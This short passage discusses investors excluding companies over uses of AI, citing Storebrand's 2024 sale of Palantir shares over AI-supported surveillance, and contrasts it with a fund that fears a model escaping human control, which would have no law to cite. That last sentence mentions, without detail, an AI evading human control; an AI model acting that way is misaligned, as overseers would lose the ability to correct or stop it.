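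Investors have already excluded a company over a particular use of AI. In October 2024 Storebrand, a private Norwegian fund manager, sold about $24 million of shares in Palantir, an American data company, because it was concerned that Palantir's products for Israel, including AI systems for predictive policing, supported surveillance of Palestinians. Storebrand could rely on established human rights and humanitarian law. A fund worried that a model might escape human control would have no comparable law to cite, and would have to persuade its savers that the danger was real before it sold anything.
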